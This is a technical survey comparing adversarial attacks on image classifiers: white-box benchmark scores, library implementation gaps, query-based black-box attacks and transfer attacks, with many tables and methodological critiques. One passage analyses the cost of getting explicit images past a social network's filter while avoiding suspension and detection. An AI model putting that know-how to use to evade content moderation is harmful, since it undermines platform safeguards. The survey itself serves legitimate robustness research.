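| Norm | CIFAR-10, best | CIFAR-10, next | ImageNet, best | ImageNet, next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4 | FMN, 85.3 | σ-zero, 99.8 | FMN, 87.5 |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | APGD, 90.9 | APGD, 98.0 | PDPGD, 97.3 |
| ℓ2 | DDN and APGD, 92.9 | APGDt, 92.2 | DDN, 98.6 | APGDt, 98.1 |
| ℓ∞ | APGDt, 97.6 | APGD, 97.5 | APGDt, 99.2 | PDPGD and FMN, 98.2 |

APGD and APGDt are fixed-budget attacks, and the other four are minimum-norm attacks. APGDt targets several wrong labels in turn and keeps the best result. APGD does surprisingly well, given that the search over ε leaves each of its ten runs only about a tenth of the passes.

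Many of the gaps are too small to matter. In a separate CIFAR-10 test under ℓ∞, Cinà and colleagues processed images one at a time instead of in batches, and APGD led APGDt by 98.5 to 97.7. σ-zero's lead under ℓ0 is much more convincing.

Averages can also hide large differences between victims. The scores for three ℓ2 attacks on the five CIFAR-10 models show how DDN and APGD came to tie:

| Victim model | DDN | APGD | ALMA |
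|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.9 |
| Certified defence | 88.7 | 81.1 | 82.8 |
| Adversarial training for unseen attacks | 97.9 | 96.6 | 62.5 |
| Gradient obfuscation | 83.2 | 92.8 | 37.6 |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 96.6 | 96.0 | 98.4 |
| Average | 92.9 | 92.9 | 76.0 |

DDN is clearly better against the certified defence, which comes with a mathematical guarantee for small perturbations, while APGD is clearly better against gradient obfuscation, which makes the gradients less useful to an attacker. ALMA ranks well outside the top five by average score, but it had the highest score against the last model, so someone testing a similar model should try it.

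FAB gives a more extreme example under ℓ∞. One version scored 98.4 against the model with adversarial training for unseen attacks, and 0.6 against the model with gradient obfuscation. It still fooled the obfuscated model on 99.9% of images, but its perturbations were nearly always about as large as the largest the pool needed for any image, or larger. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues warn that many defences have looked robust only because they made gradient-based attacks fail, and more rigorous tests later broke them. A tester who had only FAB would probably have mistaken the obfuscated model for a robust one.

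Cinà and colleagues looked for features that the leading attacks share. Nearly all of them normalise or project the gradient, so its original length does not determine the step size. None of the top-ranked attacks uses a fixed step size. These are useful hints for designing an attack, but the leaders differ in many other ways, and the benchmark did not measure the effect of each feature separately.

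The people who ran the test also had an interest in the outcome. Members of the team designed σ-zero, DDN, FMN and ALMA, and two of them wrote AdvLib, one of the libraries that did best. The limit of 2,000 passes matches the 1,000 steps used in several earlier papers, including those that introduced DDN and FMN. This doesn't show that the ranking is biased. APGD and PDPGD came from other researchers and did very well, and the code is public. An independent rerun would still be useful, especially for ℓ0, where the team's own attack won by a wide margin.

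### The same attack in different code

An attack's implementation can matter more than the choice of attack. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ1, the ART library's version of APGD, with its five random starts, scored about 26, while the original code scored 90.9. Against the model trained with data augmentation, the ART version scored 3 and the original scored 97.

With no limit on ε, the ART version fooled the models on 98.8% of images, so its success rate alone would not have revealed that its perturbations were much too large. A developer who used this version to test a new defence would conclude that the defence was far more robust than it is.

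*Evaluating the Evaluators*, the 2025 follow-up, attributes the score of 90.9 to AdvLib instead of the original code. However, the scores for individual models average about 91 for the original code and 81 for AdvLib, which supports the earlier account.

On ImageNet, the original version of APGD did much worse than AdvLib's:

| Norm | AdvLib | Original code | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 95.9 | 36.2 | 59.7 |
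| ℓ∞ | 97.0 | 39.1 | 57.9 |

Cinà and colleagues point out that the two versions use different default losses. The original uses cross-entropy, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct label, while AdvLib uses the difference of logits ratio, which depends on gaps between the model's raw class scores. The loss is a plausible cause of the gap on ImageNet, but they don't report a test that changed only the loss. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, the original code was slightly ahead, averaging 92.9 against 90.8, so either the loss matters far more on ImageNet or something else contributed to the gap there.

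It would be convenient if one library were good throughout, but a library's quality can vary from one attack to the next. The scores for individual models give these averages for CIFAR-10 under ℓ2:

| Attack | Foolbox | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| BIM (the basic iterative method) | 88.3 | ART, 22.6 |
| FMN | 53.9 | AdvLib, 90.8 |

Foolbox's version of BIM is much better than the other versions. Its version of FMN is much worse, except under ℓ1, where it is as good as the others.

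Cinà and colleagues found that the original code for the BB attack crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified after the first stage. The Foolbox version of the FMN attack can also crash under ℓ0.

The TorchAttacks library's version of APGD failed less obviously. Against the undefended CIFAR-10 model under ℓ2, it made one forward pass and no backward passes, and its 5.2% success rate presumably consists of images the model already got wrong. But in the separate ℓ∞ test with one image at a time, Cinà and colleagues list it at 98.5, the same as the original and AdvLib versions. The fault therefore seems to lie in how the code or the benchmark handled batches rather than in the attack itself.

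This entry also shows that the published scores are unreliable for attacks that often fail. An attack that changes nothing should score 0 by the formula, but the table gives this one 66.2. Its average over the five models is 63, well above the 40.6 for Foolbox's version of DeepFool, which fooled the models on 98.6% of images. Anyone using the lower half of the ranking should therefore check the success rate with unlimited ε first. The problem should hardly affect most of the top-ranked attacks, which succeeded on nearly every image.

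### What an equal number of passes leaves unequal

AttackBench runs nearly every attack with its implementation's default settings. This prevents testers from tuning the attacks they favour, and it reflects what many users do. But a default chosen for a different purpose can make a good attack perform poorly. For example, the ART version of APGD might do much better with one random start instead of five.

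Cinà and colleagues made an exception for the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack and shortened it to fit within 2,000 passes. They had little choice, because most versions take 10,000 steps by default and repeat the whole process several times. But an attack designed for long runs may need different settings in a short one.

PDPGD scored only 39.3 under ℓ0 on CIFAR-10 with its default method for limiting the number of changed pixels. Scionis and colleagues later replaced that method with one meant to change fewer pixels. A fairer test might allow every attack the same small amount of tuning, on images not used for the final scores, and report both default and tuned results.

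The number of passes is a good measure for comparing algorithms because it does not depend on the hardware, but it is a poor guide to running time. On ImageNet under ℓ1, APGD made 1,366 passes in 1,086 seconds, while PDPGD made 1,998 passes in 339 seconds. Each APGD pass therefore took nearly five times as long on average, and APGD's score was only 0.7 points higher.

Much of the difference in running time seems to come from how the software handles batches. On CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, the five leading attacks took between 282 and 712 seconds in batches of 128 images. The two fastest came from AdvLib, the only library that lets a fixed-budget attack use a different ε for each image in a batch. When Cinà and colleagues ran images one at a time, all five took between 8.8 and 12.4 seconds. Better software alone could therefore change how the attacks rank on running time.

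Because the goal in AttackBench is to find the smallest perturbation, a fixed-budget attack divides its 2,000 passes among ten values of ε. Someone who only wants to know a model's robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 could use all 2,000 passes at that value. The attack that ranks first in AttackBench may not be the best choice for that measurement.

Scionis and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this handicap with a minimum-norm version of APGD. It starts from an estimate of the distance to the nearest wrong label, then reduces ε after a success and increases it after a failure, all within a single run. They did not compare it with the older version, which uses a separate search, so their results do not show how much the change helps.

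A single limit on passes has the same weakness as a single ε, because one attack may be ahead after 200 passes and another after 2,000. Scionis and colleagues also criticise the uniform limit because some attacks hardly improve after their first 100 or 200 passes. They recorded each attack's best distance every ten passes, up to 1,000, and used the results to build ensembles that divide a total budget among several attacks. A benchmark could use the same records to plot each attack's score against the number of passes, which is more informative than a ranking at one limit.

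### How the pool affects the score

A score of 1 means that an attack matched the best perturbations in the pool, but smaller ones may exist. The ℓ0 pool had only six implementations and the ℓ2 pool had 42, so σ-zero's score of 98.4 in ℓ0 does not show that it comes closer to the true minimum than DDN, which scored 92.9 in ℓ2. A strong attack in a pool of weak ones will score well because it is compared mostly with its own results.

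A large pool also sets a standard that no single attack could be expected to meet. The 42 ℓ2 implementations could together make up to 84,000 passes on each image, while each attack was limited to 2,000. A score slightly below 1 therefore does not indicate a fault in the attack.

Even a large pool can miss small perturbations if its attacks share a weakness. All the attacks in AttackBench rely on gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their own pool has the same limitation and cannot faithfully evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients. On a model with such a defence, every attack might miss a much smaller perturbation, and the best of them would still score close to 1.

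The hardest image in the test set can have a large effect too, because it determines ε₀. Suppose that in the example above, attack B needed a distance of 1.0 on image 10 instead of 0.5, and nothing else changed. The box would grow to 0.80, and the scores would become:

| | ε₀ = 0.5 | ε₀ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 0.24/0.30 = 0.80 | 0.59/0.65 = 0.91 |
| Attack B | 0.26/0.30 = 0.87 | 0.61/0.65 = 0.94 |

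Attack A gains 11 points although its performance has not changed, and B's lead shrinks by half. One unusually resistant image can push all the scores towards 1 and make weak attacks look effective. For the same reason, scores from different datasets or norms are not comparable. The leaders' higher scores on ImageNet may be due as much to its hardest images and smaller pool as to the attacks themselves. Publishing the curves along with the scores would let readers check.

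Adding a new attack can reverse the order of two old ones. Suppose attack C scores 0.80 on one model and 0.90 on another, while attack D scores 0.90 and 0.75. C leads on average, 0.85 to 0.825. A new attack then finds such small perturbations on the second model that every old score there is halved. C's average falls to 0.625 and D's to 0.6375, so D is now ahead. The order reverses because the second model, where C did better, now counts for less in the comparison.

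A rank is therefore meaningful only with the date and contents of the pool. When the paper appeared in April 2025, Cinà and colleagues promised a continuously updated leaderboard. *Evaluating the Evaluators* repeated the promise later that year but reported no new experiments. Cinà and colleagues' project website gives the same totals as the paper, 20 attacks and 102 implementations. Anyone citing its leaderboard as a current ranking should first check whether it includes newer attacks, such as the minimum-norm version of APGD.

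## Comparing attacks that query the victim

An attacker without the victim model's weights has to work from its outputs, and each output requires a query. A comparison of query-based attacks therefore has to measure both how often an attack succeeds and how many queries it uses.

### How the attacks spend their queries

Score-based attacks try to shrink the gap between the correct label's score and the next highest. Estimating the gradient one pixel value at a time would take at least 150,528 queries for a 224 × 224 colour image, so later attacks such as NES measure the slope along a limited number of random directions and combine the results.

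The Square attack uses random search instead. It recolours a randomly placed square, keeps the change if the gap shrinks, then tries another square, so each attempt uses one query. Suya and colleagues report that gradient estimation tends to do better when the goal is the smallest perturbation, while random search tends to do better when ε is fixed, especially under ℓ∞.

Most label-only attacks start with an image that the model labels differently from the original, then move it towards the original. The Boundary Attack does this in random steps, keeping those that bring the image closer without restoring the correct label. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) say in *Rewriting the Budget* that it takes over 100,000 queries on datasets such as ImageNet.

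HopSkipJump replaces the random walk with an estimate of the best direction. From a point x on the boundary, it tries n small random steps δuᵢ and computes

estimated direction = (1/n) · Σ φᵢuᵢ

Here φᵢ is 1 if x + δuᵢ gets a wrong label and −1 if it gets the correct one, so the average points away from the correct label. The attack moves in that direction, then finds the boundary again with a binary search along the line back to the original image. Each query halves the remaining interval, so ten queries locate the boundary to within about a thousandth of the line's length.

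RayS is designed for ℓ∞ limits. It changes every pixel value by the same amount r, so it searches only over whether each value goes up or down. It reverses these directions for half the image at a time, then for quarters, eighths and so on, and keeps a reversal if the model misclassifies the image at a smaller r.

Counting steps is no fairer here than for white-box attacks. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Sign-OPT, another label-only attack, typically tries 200 random directions before each step.

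### What to hold equal

In a fair test, every attack has the same victim, images, goal, feedback, ε and query limit. Several of these can differ within one published table. The ImageNet table in *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists NES with an ℓ∞ change of 0.05, Bandits with an ℓ2 change of 5, and qFool with no success rate. The new attack had a limit of 3,500 queries, while its competitors had 10,000. Reaching 100% success with the lower limit would be impressive if every attack used the same ε, but the table doesn't compare them at the same ε.

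**Starting image.** A label-only attack has less searching to do if it starts closer to the boundary. On ResNet-50, Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured the average ℓ∞ distance to the boundary from different starting directions. It was 0.363 for random Gaussian noise, 0.362 for a picture from another class, and 0.078 for a pattern based on the frequencies in the original image. Generating that last pattern requires no queries. If one attack starts from it and another from noise, the first may do better because of its starting point, even if its search is no better. Running both searches from both starting points would separate the two effects.

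Finding a starting point is harder for a targeted attack. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GuidedRay*, moved ImageNet pictures toward other images, using only whether each pixel value should go up or down. They reached the target class in 10.12% of cases when the other image came from that class, and in 0.52% when it came from a different class. Their attack generates variations on one or more target-class pictures and uses one query to check each direction. These pictures are a resource for the attacker, so a comparison should give every attack the same number of them.

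**Setup queries.** The count should include every query to the victim, even those used to find a starting point or choose settings. DPAttack, by Liu, Zhang and colleagues, can choose a setting separately for each image, which takes about 15 queries on standard models and 25 on robust ones. Its success rate drops when the query limit is below 20. They suggest choosing the setting on a few images and reusing it, which makes sense for an attacker with many images. But the per-image count then leaves out the tuning queries, so a paper should report them separately.

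Even when every attack uses the same number of surrogates, a comparison can be unfair if some surrogates are much better suited to the victim. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) tested BASES, an attack that uses queries to adjust how much weight it gives each of several surrogates. Against the most robust victims, its success rate rose from 1.26% to 12.55% when the surrogates were robust models too.

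### Why average query counts mislead

Papers often report the mean number of queries over successful attacks only, as Zheng and colleagues do. Suppose two attacks each try 100 images with a limit of 10,000 queries per image:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Images solved at 100 queries each | 60 | the same 60 |
| Images solved at 1,000 queries each | 0 | 30 |
| Images unsolved after 10,000 queries | 40 | 10 |
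| Mean queries over successes | 100 | 400 |
| Median queries over successes | 100 | 100 |
| Mean divided by success rate | 167 | 444 |
| All queries divided by successes | 6,767 | 1,511 |

Attack B does everything A does and solves 30 more images, yet its mean is four times as high. The median does not show the difference at all. Zheng and colleagues divide the mean by the success rate to measure how hard a model is to attack, but ranking attacks by this ratio would still put A ahead. Counting the queries spent on failures gives the right order here, although the values depend heavily on the limit. With a limit of 1,000, they would be 767 for A and 511 for B.

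Liu, Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with their own results. On ImageNet, DPAttack sometimes had a higher mean than a version of Bounce, an older label-only attack. They explain that DPAttack succeeded on hard images where Bounce failed, and that Bounce's failures didn't count toward its mean.

The query limit also affects the mean query count. Raising the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 can add only successes that took more than 1,000 queries, so the same attack may look less efficient in a paper that allowed more queries.

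A better comparison is a plot of the share of all images solved against the number of queries. In the example, both curves reach 60% at 100 queries, and B's rises to 90% at 1,000 while A's stays flat, so B is never behind. If two curves cross, the better attack depends on how many queries the attacker can make. A paper without room for a plot can give success rates at several query limits, as Yuan and colleagues do for 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries.

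When a label-only attack looks for the smallest change, the tester can record the smallest distance found so far after each query. For any ε, counting the images whose distance is at most ε then gives a success curve that can be plotted alongside those of fixed-budget attacks.

### Choosing a baseline

ODS-RGF uses surrogate models to choose search directions, but its inventors compared it with a Square attack that had no surrogates. Suya and colleagues beat ODS-RGF with a simpler combination, Hybrid-Square, which uses surrogates only to build examples to try before running Square. Hybrid-Square needed a mean of 117 queries, compared with 2,317 for Square alone. This comparison is fairly safe because both attacks succeeded on every image, so neither mean leaves out hard images. Most of the reduction must have come from the surrogates. If each transferred example took one query, and the remaining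 images were no easier than average for Square, then Square had to run on at most about 5% of the images.

An attack with an extra resource needs a baseline that uses the same resource in the simplest way. Another useful baseline would be a transfer attack with no further search, which would show how much the later queries add.

The top-k attack that mostly did worse than SignFlip, a label-only attack, was also based on Square. Suya and colleagues tested it on targeted attacks in which the attacker receives only the top label and its score, with a limit of 100,000 queries. It starts from an image of the target class and gradually moves towards the original image, keeping the target class as the top label so that its score stays visible.

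A comparison with NES alone would have made the attack look like a clear advance. The baselines for a new attack should therefore include the best attacks that need less feedback from the victim. Losing to one of them suggests that the new attack makes poor use of the extra feedback.

Suya and colleagues also report a success rate of over 30% for their adapted attack, but they don't say how many queries it used, so it can't be compared with the 20% they report for the best label-only attack at 10,000 queries.

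### BlackboxBench and later comparisons

BlackboxBench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, was a large attempt to compare such attacks under the same conditions. Its query-based part covers 13 label-only and 16 score-based attacks. The software divides every attack into four parts: choosing a starting point, querying the victim, generating a change, and deciding whether to accept it. Attacks share as much code as possible, so that differences in results come from the methods.

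Zheng and colleagues tested attacks on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, using six victim models, and on 1,000 ImageNet images, using eight. Their main ImageNet tests limited perturbations to 0.03 under ℓ∞ and 3 under ℓ2. They allowed untargeted attacks 10,000 queries per image and targeted attacks 100,000, because most targeted attacks could not produce even one adversarial example with 10,000. The target was the label the victim ranked in the middle.

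Label-only attacks became both more successful and more efficient from 2017 to 2022. Most score-based attacks before 2022 improved one but worsened the other. Attacks that combine queries with surrogate models then improved both. CISA was the best label-only attack and MCG the best score-based one, but both use surrogates. Among attacks without surrogates, RayS and Square led the random-search groups. The overall ranking therefore reflects both the benefit of surrogates and the quality of the search, so a separate ranking would be more useful to someone without surrogates.

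The advantage of surrogates also depends on ε. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the leading attacks with surrogates do better at any budget, but they report 31% success for both MCG and Square at ε = 1/255. At 32/255, every score-based attack except NES (79%) reached 100%, so a test at that budget could hardly distinguish them.

Their tests on defended models give another reason not to rely on query counts. Adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples, greatly reduced success rates but left the query counts of successful attacks about the same, so a table of mean queries alone would make it look almost useless. A defence that adds random noise to each input mainly increased the number of queries.

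BlackboxBench covers attacks published up to 2023, and more recent evidence is scattered. Djilani and colleagues tested 13 transfer and query-based attacks on ImageNet at ε = 4/255 and found that even the most advanced performed poorly against simple adversarially trained models. They argue that earlier benchmarks relied too much on weak defences and were therefore misleading.

Two papers from 2026 report large gains at much lower query limits. Yuan and colleagues compared GuidedRay with five other targeted label-only attacks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and it had the highest success rate at all four limits up to 5,000 queries. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that, with only 50 queries on ResNet-50, DPAttack's success rate exceeded that of ADBA, a faster relative of RayS, by 32.5%. They used 200 images per test, so a success rate of 50% has a 95% interval of about ±7 points. DPAttack's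 lead is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but much smaller leads could be.

These results don't show whether GuidedRay or DPAttack is better, because one was tested on targeted attacks and the other on untargeted ones. In both papers, the inventors of the winning attack also ran the comparison. An independent test of both, with the same starting images and limits, would be more convincing.

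### Costs a query count leaves out

An attack can save queries by doing more computation on the attacker's own machine. BayesOpt chooses each query using a statistical model of all the previous ones, which needs more time and memory as queries accumulate. Suya and colleagues compared the label-only version of BayesOpt with RayS on Inception v3. BayesOpt had a higher success rate at low query counts, but RayS had a much higher one for the same running time. In the full-score setting, Square beat BayesOpt on both measures.

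For attacks on language models, *Fair ASR* (2026) similarly recommends using calls to the victim as the main budget and reporting calls to the attacker's own models separately.

Running time also depends on whether an attack can send several queries at once. *GreedyPixel* (2025) describes an attack that used slightly more queries than its competitor BruSLe in one test (1,620 against 1,509) but finished sooner. The attack can process eight queries in parallel, an advantage that could disappear on a service that accepts one request at a time. Under a limit of one query per second, 10,000 queries would take nearly three hours for a single image.

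Queries that get flagged may hurt the attacker far more than those that don't. Salmani and colleagues consider someone trying to get explicit images past a social network's filter. On X, their example, an account can make 2,400 posts a day but faces suspension after roughly 5 to 10 violations. About half the queries in an ordinary label-only attack get flagged, so an account suspended after 10 violations would last about 20 posts.

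Earlier "stealthy" attacks reduce the number of flagged queries, but can make about a million unflagged queries for every 100 flagged ones. If the attacker opens a new account after reaching either limit, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts and the unflagged ones about 400. Salmani and colleagues therefore minimise

total cost = c* × flagged queries + unflagged queries

where c* is the cost of a flagged query relative to an unflagged one. In this example, a flagged query uses a tenth of an account and an unflagged one 1/2,400, so c* is 240. Suppose one attack needs 1,000 queries, 500 of them flagged, and another needs 5,000, with 50 flagged. The first is five times cheaper if all queries cost the same, but with c* = 240 its cost is 120,500 against 16,950. A benchmark that records flagged and unflagged queries separately lets readers apply their own value of c*.

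A service may also notice the attack, because query-based attacks tend to send long runs of similar images. The Blacklight defence tracks past queries to detect such runs. Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that it detected none of DPAttack's attempts. Other detectors might do better, so a comparison should name the detector and record how many queries each attack makes before the first alarm.

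## Comparing transfer attacks

A transfer attack gets no feedback from the victim model. Its success rate depends on both the attack and how similar the surrogate is to the victim, and optimizing the attack further on the surrogate can even lower it. I-FGSM almost always fools the surrogate, but the changes it makes to an image tend to exploit peculiarities of that model. Most newer transfer attacks are designed to prevent this overfitting. Some average the gradients from several altered copies of the image, and others disrupt the middle layers of the network, whose features different models are more likely to share.

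### Surrogates, victims and saved images

TA-Bench, an early benchmark, shows how much the choice of surrogate matters. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) implemented more than 30 attacks and used each of ten models in turn as the surrogate, with the other nine as victims. They used 5,000 ImageNet images that every victim classified correctly, with ε = 8/255 and 100 iterations. Their strongest basic attack combined momentum with several random changes to the image, such as added noise, shifts and resizing. It cut the victims' average accuracy to 32.7% with a Vision Transformer as the surrogate, 35.7% with ResNet-50, and 58.6% with Inception v3.

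Papers need to specify how the surrogate was trained as well as its architecture. TA-Bench includes two transformers, ViT-B and DeiT-B, that share an architecture but were trained differently. An attack called SE left the victims with 35.9% accuracy when it used ViT-B as the surrogate and 18.6% when it used DeiT-B. A model's full name can also be ambiguous. Wang and colleagues point out that the software library torchvision now has new ResNet weights that are harder to attack, so two papers that both test "ResNet-50" may be testing different models.

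The victim's preprocessing has a smaller effect. Many deployed classifiers resize and crop each image first, but some researchers skip this step when they test transfer attacks. In TA-Bench, including the resizing and cropping raised the victims' average accuracy under I-FGSM from 86.2% to 87.8%.

Rounding can also weaken an attack. Wang and colleagues warn that several studies test altered images as floating-point numbers, although an attacker would normally have to save them as files. If each step moves a pixel by 1.6/255, three steps in the same direction move it by 4.8/255, which is rounded to 5/255 in an ordinary PNG file. JPEG compression changes the pixels further and can push some of them past ε. A fair test therefore requires saving every image, reloading it, and checking that it is still within ε.

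Whether a test shows a difference between attacks also depends on the perturbation budget, ε, and the victim models. Suya and colleagues found that nearly every attack they tried fooled undefended victims on almost all images when ε was large enough. Halving ε from 16/255 to 8/255 brought success rates below 60% in some cases. Against an adversarially trained victim, the best and worst attacks were about 30 percentage points apart. The ranking also changed, as SMIMI-FGSM, a variant of the momentum attack MI-FGSM, did best in most settings but lost to two other variants on one defended victim.

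### The benchmark of Wang and colleagues

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published results for more than a hundred transfer attacks, all at ε = 16/255 and on the same 1,000 images. Untargeted attacks had ten iterations and targeted ones 300. Unless an attack required something else, they built the examples on ResNet-50. They then tested them on eight standard models, four of them convolutional networks (including ResNet-50 itself) and four transformers, and on five defences:

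- **AT** is an adversarially trained model.
- **HGD** removes noise from the image before classifying it.
- **RS**, or randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies and takes a vote.
- **NRP** uses a trained network to clean the image.
- **DiffPure** cleans the image with a diffusion model.

The table gives success rates for eight of the untargeted attacks. The last column is a recalculation that leaves out ResNet-50.

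| Attack | Main idea | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer | AT | Average of 13 | Average of other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | one step | 49.2 | 11.9 | 40.0 | 30.3 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | ten steps | 99.6 | 7.5 | 39.7 | 27.7 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | adds momentum | 99.9 | 14.5 | 40.6 | 38.3 | 33.1 |
| VMI-FGSM | also samples gradients nearby | 99.6 | 31.9 | 41.9 | 52.7 | 48.8 |
| MEF | seeks a flat region of the loss | 99.3 | 68.4 | 47.6 | 77.5 | 75.7 |
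| DEM | averages over resized copies | 99.9 | 48.2 | 45.5 | 68.1 | 65.5 |
| DRA | fine-tunes the surrogate | 94.3 | 75.3 | 70.8 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| OPS | random transformations and perturbations | 99.8 | 90.6 | 60.9 | 91.2 | 90.4 |

OPS, from 2025, has the highest average. It fooled the Vision Transformer on 90.6% of images even though its gradients came from a convolutional network. DRA, from 2022, did better than OPS on the adversarially trained model.

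Many newer attacks did not improve on older ones. The table of gradient-based attacks lists 21 methods later than VMI-FGSM (2021). Ten of them have lower averages, including two from 2024, GI-FGSM (44.7%) and AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%). Among attacks that transform the image, seven of the 15 listed after DEM (2020) score below it. MaskBlock (2025) averages 41.8%, compared with 68.1% for DEM. Wang and colleagues suggest that the papers introducing some later attacks left strong baselines out of their comparisons.

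Wang and colleagues' results give little support to their conclusion that, in attacks on several surrogates at once, methods that adjust the weight of each surrogate do better than simple averaging. Simple averaging scores 66.8%, ahead of SVRE (66.2%), SMER (65.3%) and CWA (59.7%). AdaEA beats it by 0.3 points, too small a lead to mean much on 1,000 images. MBA, which samples many variants of a model instead of adjusting surrogate weights, does clearly better at 74.1%.

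Wang and colleagues report that for targeted attacks, image transformations designed for that purpose generally beat those designed for untargeted attacks, with a method called Everywhere leading at 41.3%. But L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, averages 56.6% in the same table.

Another entry in that table looks wrong. OPS makes the adversarially trained model predict the chosen label on 45.2% of images, but does so on only 19.7% for the undefended VGG-16. No other attack in the table exceeds 0.2% on the adversarially trained model. The 45.2% could include all errors instead of only those with the chosen label, and it should be checked before anyone cites it.

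The ranking of attacks also changes with the victim, which an average doesn't show. DIM, which randomly resizes and pads the image, averages 49.6%, and TIM, which shifts it, averages 38.8%. But TIM does better against DiffPure, which cleans its inputs with a diffusion model, by 32.3% to 19.9%. Someone attacking such a system would pick the weaker of the two attacks if they relied on the averages.

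### Taking the surrogate out of the average

The published averages include white-box success on ResNet-50, which favours attacks that overfit.

FGSM's average success rate across the 13 models is 30.3%, which is 2.6 points higher than I-FGSM's. Excluding ResNet-50, where FGSM's success rate is 49.2%, lowers FGSM's average to 28.7%. I-FGSM's average falls much further, to 21.7%, so FGSM's lead grows to 7.0 points.

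In other cases the correction reverses the order. SU and IDAA are both targeted attacks built on ResNet-50:

| Attack | On ResNet-50 | Average of 13 | Average of other 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0 | 10.8 | 3.4 |
| IDAA | 34.3 | 8.7 | 6.6 |

SU leads in the published averages, but IDAA transfers almost twice as well. SU's perfect score on its own surrogate contributes 7.7 of the 10.8 points in its average.

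The problem is larger for the attacks on several surrogates, because they use four of the 13 models to build the examples. Without those four, simple averaging falls from 66.8% to 52.2% but still beats SVRE, SMER and CWA. TA-Bench avoids the problem by leaving the current surrogate out of each average.

### Errors the victim would have made anyway

The weaker attacks, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, all succeed about 40% of the time against the adversarially trained model, although their success rates differ by more than 20 points on VGG-16. The rates on the adversarially trained model are probably similar because Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, including errors the model already makes on unaltered images.

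They do not report that ordinary error, so nobody can work out the exact share from their tables. ADA has the lowest success rate of any untargeted attack on this model, at 38.4%. Unless ADA corrected more mistakes than it caused, the ordinary error is at most 38.4%.

Other defended models give an idea of how low it could be. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, tested 17 defended ImageNet models that misclassified 28.3% of unaltered images on average. With each of these two values as the ordinary error e, and assuming that the attacks leave those errors wrong, the published rates convert to these success rates on initially correct images:

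| Attack | Published rate | If e is 28.3% | If e is 38.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.0 | 16.3 | 2.6 |
| MEF | 47.6 | 26.9 | 14.9 |
| OPS | 60.9 | 45.5 | 36.5 |
| DRA | 70.8 | 59.3 | 52.6 |

Even at the lower value, about 70% of FGSM's "successes" would be errors the model makes without any attack. The higher value seems closer to the truth, because many different attacks score between 39% and 42%. With either value, OPS and DRA cause many errors that the model would not otherwise make.

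The attacks on this model stay in the same order, but the size of the differences between them changes a great deal. OPS looks about one and a half times as effective as FGSM in the published figures, but it could be three to 14 times as effective on initially correct images. A row for unaltered images, which Fenaux and colleagues include in their tables, would settle the question.

Targeted attacks hardly suffer from this problem, since an ordinary mistake rarely matches the label the attacker chose.

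### Equal iterations or equal time

The limit of 10 iterations is a convention, as is the limit of 40 that Suya and colleagues took from earlier work on targeted attacks. To see what comparisons at these limits miss, they selected 11 attacks with a wide range of running times. They generated examples using four surrogates together, with ε = 16/255, and recorded the success rate on the victim after every iteration. They used 100 ImageNet images that all the victims classified correctly.

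In the targeted test on DenseNet-201, running the attacks for longer affected success rates much more than the choice between MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM. MIDI-FGSM overtook SMI-FGSM once both had 30 minutes per batch of five images. Longer runs raised MIDI-FGSM's success rate from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it still took less time than Admix-FGSM needed for 40 iterations. Anyone who compared the attacks at 40 iterations would probably have dismissed MIDI-FGSM. SMIMI-FGSM, which was already strong, also improved, from about 75% to 85%.

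With 100 images, the gap between those two attacks could be due to chance, but a rise of 60 points could not. The more serious limitation is that running time depends on the hardware and the code. Suya and colleagues ran everything on one type of graphics card and used small batches so that every attack would fit in its memory. The generous time limit also makes large tests slow. At 30 minutes for five images, testing one attack on 1,000 images would take 100 hours.

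Counting gradient computations is an easier compromise, and it distinguishes attacks that run the same number of iterations but compute different numbers of gradients. VMI-FGSM adds variance tuning to MI-FGSM and, according to Li and colleagues, computes gradients 20 times in each iteration. With that setting, ten iterations require about 200 gradient computations, compared with ten for MI-FGSM.

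Li and colleagues compared three compute-intensive methods, variance tuning, IR and TAIG, with simple baselines. Each baseline made the same kind of random changes to the image as the method it was compared with, averaged the gradients, and used the same number of gradient computations. All three baselines reduced the victim models' accuracy more than the published methods did. The published methods' gains therefore probably came from the random changes and averaging rather than from the ideas their inventors emphasised.

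Some of the ten newer attacks that lost to VMI-FGSM may have lost because they used far less computation. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting how much computation each attack uses, but their tables of success rates do not include it. An attack that scores 45% with ten gradients may be a better idea than one that scores 53% with 200, but finding out would require testing both with equal computation.

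### When to stop

Running an attack for longer does not always help, and the attacker can't see the victim's output to decide when to stop. Suya and colleagues found that the altered image fools the surrogates almost at once, while success on the victim is still low and rising, so stopping at that point is too early.

The surrogates' loss is not a reliable guide to success on the victim either. In the targeted test on DenseNet-201, success on the victim levelled off after roughly 500 to 750 seconds, although the surrogates' loss kept improving. When the victim was an adversarially trained Inception v3, success peaked after about ten iterations, while the surrogates' loss improved until the end of the run.

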